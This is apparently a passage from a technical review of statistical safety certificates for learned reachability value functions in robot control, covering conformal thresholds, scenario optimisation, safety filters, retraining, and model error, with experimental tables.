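The main test had three cars that drive at constant speed and can only steer, which gives nine state variables. The failure-free set covered 0.56 of the state space, with a safety level of 99.999 per cent. Lowering the threshold expanded the certified set to 0.81 of the state space but let in 731 failures, or 0.020 per cent of the runs. The safety level fell to 99.974 per cent, which corresponds to an upper bound of 0.026 per cent on the unsafe fraction.

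Because the samples come from inside the proposed set, ε limits the share of *accepted* states that are unsafe, whereas an ordinary conformal lower bound limits misses only over all states. Several thresholds can also be tried, since even with 1,000 fixed in advance, the union bound on the risk of a wrong certificate rises only from 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³.

### The link with scenario optimisation

Lin and Bansal derive the same bound in two ways. One uses scenario optimisation, a control engineering technique that finds the best design satisfying a constraint in every sampled situation, or in all but k that the engineer discards. Suppose the design is a single number that must be at least as large as the sampled scores. If the engineer discards the k largest scores, the best choice is the largest remaining score, which is exactly a conformal quantile. The guarantees also match, because the binomial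 tail in the scenario guarantee is another way of writing the Beta distribution of coverage in the conformal one.

*Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (2025) aims to bring ideas from adaptive conformal prediction into scenario optimisation. When a design has several adjustable parameters, scenario optimisation can fit the shape of a set and certify the set on the same samples, though each extra parameter loosens the bound. Split conformal prediction instead needs a set whose shape is already fixed.

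The conformal derivation sets the miss rate to (k + 1)/(N + 1), where k is the observed number of failures, but a conformal miss rate has to be fixed before anyone sees the data, as Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) point out in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*. They repair such arguments with a union bound over every possible k, which would raise ε from 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ in the failure-free case above. Lin and Bansal's result does not need this repair because the proposed set is fixed before sampling. The runs are therefore independent trials with one unknown failure rate, and the ordinary binomial bound holds for whatever count the engineer observes.

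### Retraining on measured margins

A bound on failures does not improve a poor critic, so Lin and Bansal also use simulated runs to correct it. They sample states, record the margin J that the learned controller achieves from each, and retrain the critic to predict J. The loss gives squared errors from underestimates a thousandth of the weight of those from overestimates, so training concentrates on unsafe states that the critic rates as safe.

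At a safety level of 99.99 per cent, retraining the network enlarged the certified set for the three cars from 0.782 to 0.80 of the state space. For a rocket that has to reach a landing zone, the set grew from 0.334 to 0.366. When the rocket also had to avoid no-go zones, the original network yielded no certified set, and the retrained one yielded 0.19. The controller was the same before and after, so retraining only improved the estimate of which states it works from.

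### Handing over to a safe controller

A robot usually has a task as well as a safety requirement. A common way to handle both is a safety filter, which lets a nominal controller pursue the task and overrides it near danger. Tabbara and colleagues use a conformal margin to decide when to override. At every step, their filter predicts the state the nominal action would lead to and computes V̂ − q̂ there. If the result is positive, the nominal controller acts. Otherwise, a learned safe controller takes over.

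To obtain q̂, Tabbara and colleagues run the safe controller from 10,000 calibration states and compute clipped scores from the margins it achieves. They take these states from trajectories generated with a filter that switches only when V̂ itself is zero or negative. The corrected filter switches earlier, so the system reaches different states, and they acknowledge that this may break exchangeability.

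They remedy this by running a second test, on the finished system. The engineer freezes the switching rule, draws fresh starting states from the distribution expected in use, runs the whole system and counts the trajectories that fail at any point. The binomial bound then gives an upper limit on the failure rate of new trajectories, whether or not q̂ was valid. If the engineer changes α because the result is disappointing, the new system must be tested on fresh runs.

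In the experiments, a simulated car had to overtake a slower car while avoiding an oncoming one. The nominal controller ignored both. Each figure comes from 50 runs with α = 0.06.

| Controller | Margin q̂ | Runs with a collision or road departure |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal only | none | 46% |
| Filter 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| Filter 2 | 2.37 | 22% |
| Filter 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| Filter 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| Filter 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
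| Ensemble, choice of member renewed at every step | one per member | 4% |
| Ensemble, one member kept until danger passes | one per member | 6% |

Every filter helped, but the one with the largest margin did worst. A smaller α, which means a larger margin, also failed to reduce violations consistently. Chance may explain part of this, given only 50 runs. Tabbara and colleagues also suggest that the safe controllers had trained mainly on states where the nominal controller was about to enter the unsafe set. Handing over control earlier puts them in unfamiliar states, where they may act badly. A more cautious threshold therefore does not guarantee safer behaviour if the controller that takes over is learned.

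The ensemble, at 4 per cent, did not beat its best member, at 2 per cent, although the difference is only one run. It did better than the members' average of about 8 per cent, which is useful to an engineer who doesn't know in advance which member is best.

However, its switching rule keeps the nominal controller in control if *any* of the five lower bounds is positive, so the decision depends on the highest bound, the one most likely to be too high. Requiring all five to be positive would avoid this, but it would also switch to the safe controllers earlier, which they seem to handle poorly.

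The second test needs many more runs than the experiment had. From two failures in 50 runs, the engineer can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 12 per cent. To show that it is below 1 per cent with the same confidence, the engineer would need 299 runs without a failure.

### Shifting the value function

Other researchers use Lin and Bansal's threshold, c, to correct the value function itself. They subtract c from the value at every state, and the certified states are those where the corrected value is positive.

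Feng and colleagues correct the learned value function after improving its training. They train the network on the usual residual together with approximate values from a planner that simulates many control sequences and keeps the best. The table compares their certified sets with those of DeepReach at a safety level of 99.9 per cent.

| System | State variables | DeepReach | With planner's values |
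|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 2 | 0% | 24.6% |
| Quadrotor avoiding a pillar | 13 | 71.3% | 93.7% |
| Model racing car | 7 | 0% | 76.1% |
| Mathematical test system | 40 | 38.2% | 97.1% |

The first three rows give shares of the state space, and the last gives shares of the true safe set. For the drone, the true safe set covers 26.2 per cent of the state space, so the improved network recovered nearly all of it.

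The drone example also shows that average error is a poor predictor of whether a method will yield a certified set. A network trained only on planner values (about ten million) had a mean squared error of 0.41, compared with 7.81 for DeepReach, but neither yielded a certified set. Evidently, the network ranked some unsafe states so high that no useful threshold excluded enough of them. The combined method had an error of 0.009.

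Kim, Sharpless and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability Barrier Networks*, shift the value function of a filter that changes the nominal action as little as it can while limiting how fast the safety value may fall, rather than switching controllers. They estimated the shift from three million simulated runs of the three-car task. Without it, between 0.8 and 2.2 per cent of test runs began in a state rated safe and ended in a collision, depending on how aggressive the filter was. The shift reduced that share to zero, but raised the share of runs that began in a state rated unsafe and ended safely from zero to between 6.8 and 16 per cent.

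The calibration runs used the learned safety controller, while these test runs used the filter. The guarantee therefore does not apply to the filter, and the absence of collisions is an experimental result.

### Training the network to err on the safe side

A constant shift lowers the value of every state, even where the network was already correct. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the network to err towards low values. DeepReach's loss penalises positive and negative residuals equally, but only positive ones push the learned value above the true one. ConDR aims for a residual of −m, where m is a small safety margin, and penalises residuals above this target more heavily than those below it. Another term in the loss keeps the network from rating every state as unsafe. The form of the network also ensures that V̂(x) never exceeds h(x). The true value obeys the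 same bound, because the smallest future distance to failure cannot exceed the present one.

Givens and colleagues prove that an exact solution of the modified equation would lie between V − mT and V, where T is the time horizon. With m = 0.02 and T = 1, that solution would never exceed V and would be at most 0.02 below it. A trained network only approximates the solution, but if its residual is at most d everywhere, V̂ − dT is still a valid lower bound. Sampling cannot prove that a limit holds everywhere, so Givens and colleagues use 200,000 sampled points to obtain a limit that covers 99 per cent of residuals with 99.9 per cent confidence. They do not call the result a formal certificate. As with Bellman residuals, the remaining 1 per cent could affect many values. Lin and Bansal's test avoids this problem by measuring complete runs.

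ConDR still reduced collisions. In a two-aircraft pursuit game with three state variables, a DeepReach filter had collisions in 4.6 per cent of runs that started in safe states, and ConDR had none. Both filters intervened on about 5.5 per cent of steps. For the three cars, collisions fell from 12.6 to 4.2 per cent without an increase in interventions. For a quadrotor, collisions fell from 8.1 to 5.2 per cent, while interventions rose from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent of steps.

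Whether training with the new loss worked better than a later shift depended on the task. In the three-variable game, a large enough shift also eliminated DeepReach's collisions, but DeepReach then intervened at least 60 per cent more often than ConDR. In a six-variable version, the researchers shifted both networks until they missed the same share of unsafe states. The regions rated unsafe were then almost equal in size, so by that measure the new loss had no advantage over a shift alone.

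An overly cautious value function can increase collisions. In one variant, which lacked the term that keeps the network from rating every state as unsafe, the network rated them all unsafe, and collisions rose to 35 per cent, compared with 18 per cent without any filter. The safety controller was then always in control, but the slope of the value function, which it uses to steer, no longer gave it useful guidance.

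### Which states the guarantee covers

A certificate of 99.974 per cent applies to states drawn as in calibration, often uniformly, so the system may meet unsafe states more than 0.026 per cent of the time in operation. In nine dimensions, a box that spans 40 per cent of the range of every variable fills only 0.026 per cent of the volume. All the unsafe states could therefore form one sizeable region, such as the states in which one car is trapped between the other two. If the system visited that region 100 times as often as uniform sampling does, 2.6 per cent of the states it met would be unsafe.

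A safety filter makes such concentration likely. The nominal controller stays in control until the corrected value reaches zero, so the safe controller nearly always takes over at the edge of the certified set. Uniform sampling puts few states there, but the filter has to detect states near the edge whose values are overestimated.

*From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) adds a local test that runs during operation. When a racing drone leaves its certified set, the method samples states in a ball around the nearest point on the set's edge and simulates the learned controller from each. It shrinks the ball until a fresh batch of simulations has no failures. If the drone is inside that ball, the learned controller stays in control. Otherwise, a planner steers the drone back towards certified states. To limit the unsafe fraction of a ball to 5 per cent with 99.9 per cent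 confidence, the paper's formula requires 317 simulated runs. In simulated races, the method overtook opponents safely more often than the methods it was compared with.

Even the local certificate applies to states drawn uniformly from the ball, not to the drone's actual state. Each new batch also gives an unsafe ball another chance to pass. Smith and colleagues leave a guarantee for the whole procedure to future work, though multiplying the risk of a wrong certificate by the maximum number of batches would bound the risk across all batches.

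In their second stage, Tabbara and colleagues test complete trajectories. This automatically accounts for the system visiting some states more often than others, because those states also appear more often in the test. The engineer then needs to know only the distribution of starting states, provided that the simulator is accurate.

### When the simulator is wrong

More simulated runs reduce the sampling error but don't correct errors in the simulator. Feng and colleagues' method does not account for disturbances or uncertain dynamics. Kim and colleagues assume a known model and exact measurements of the state. They tested their filter on three small wheeled robots with a motion-capture system, for five minutes at each of three settings. There were 12 collisions, seven of them outside the region of states used in training.

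ConDR's margin, m, gives some protection against errors in the dynamics model. If the true dynamics change the residual by no more than m and the network meets its target everywhere, the learned value is still a lower bound. Givens and colleagues tested this by making the pursuing aircraft faster and the evading one slower than the model assumed. Collision rates stayed roughly level until the relative change in speed reached about m, then rose. A margin of 0.05 thus tolerated speed errors of about 5 per cent, but larger margins made the learned unsafe region less accurate.

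Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, do without a trusted simulator. They learn a model of the dynamics from recorded trajectories and use 1,000 further trajectories to calibrate how far its predictions stray at each step. This gives a band around the predicted path, and they check whether the band touches any unsafe state. If a fraction v of N new starting states passes, their lower bound on the probability of a safe trajectory is

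( v − √( ln(2/δ) / 2N ) ) (1 − α)(1 − δ)

With the paper's settings of N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is at most 0.83, even if every starting state passes. This is far below 99.999 per cent, but it accounts for the model's errors. In CartPole, the method gave useful bounds for at least 50 steps, while policies trained by other methods had no useful bounds beyond 20 steps.

The theorem assumes that the band achieves its stated coverage for every starting state, which conformal prediction does not guarantee. A union bound needs only average coverage. It subtracts α instead of multiplying by 1 − α, which lowers the result by only 0.003 in the best case.

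Formal verification is another way to remove the sampling error. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) describes a pipeline that searches for states violating the safety conditions, retrains the network on them, and then uses mixed-integer programming to try to prove that none remain. Such a proof covers every state in the certified region, however rarely the system visits it. But the pipeline learns the dynamics from sampled data, so the proof doesn't account for differences between the learned model and the real system.
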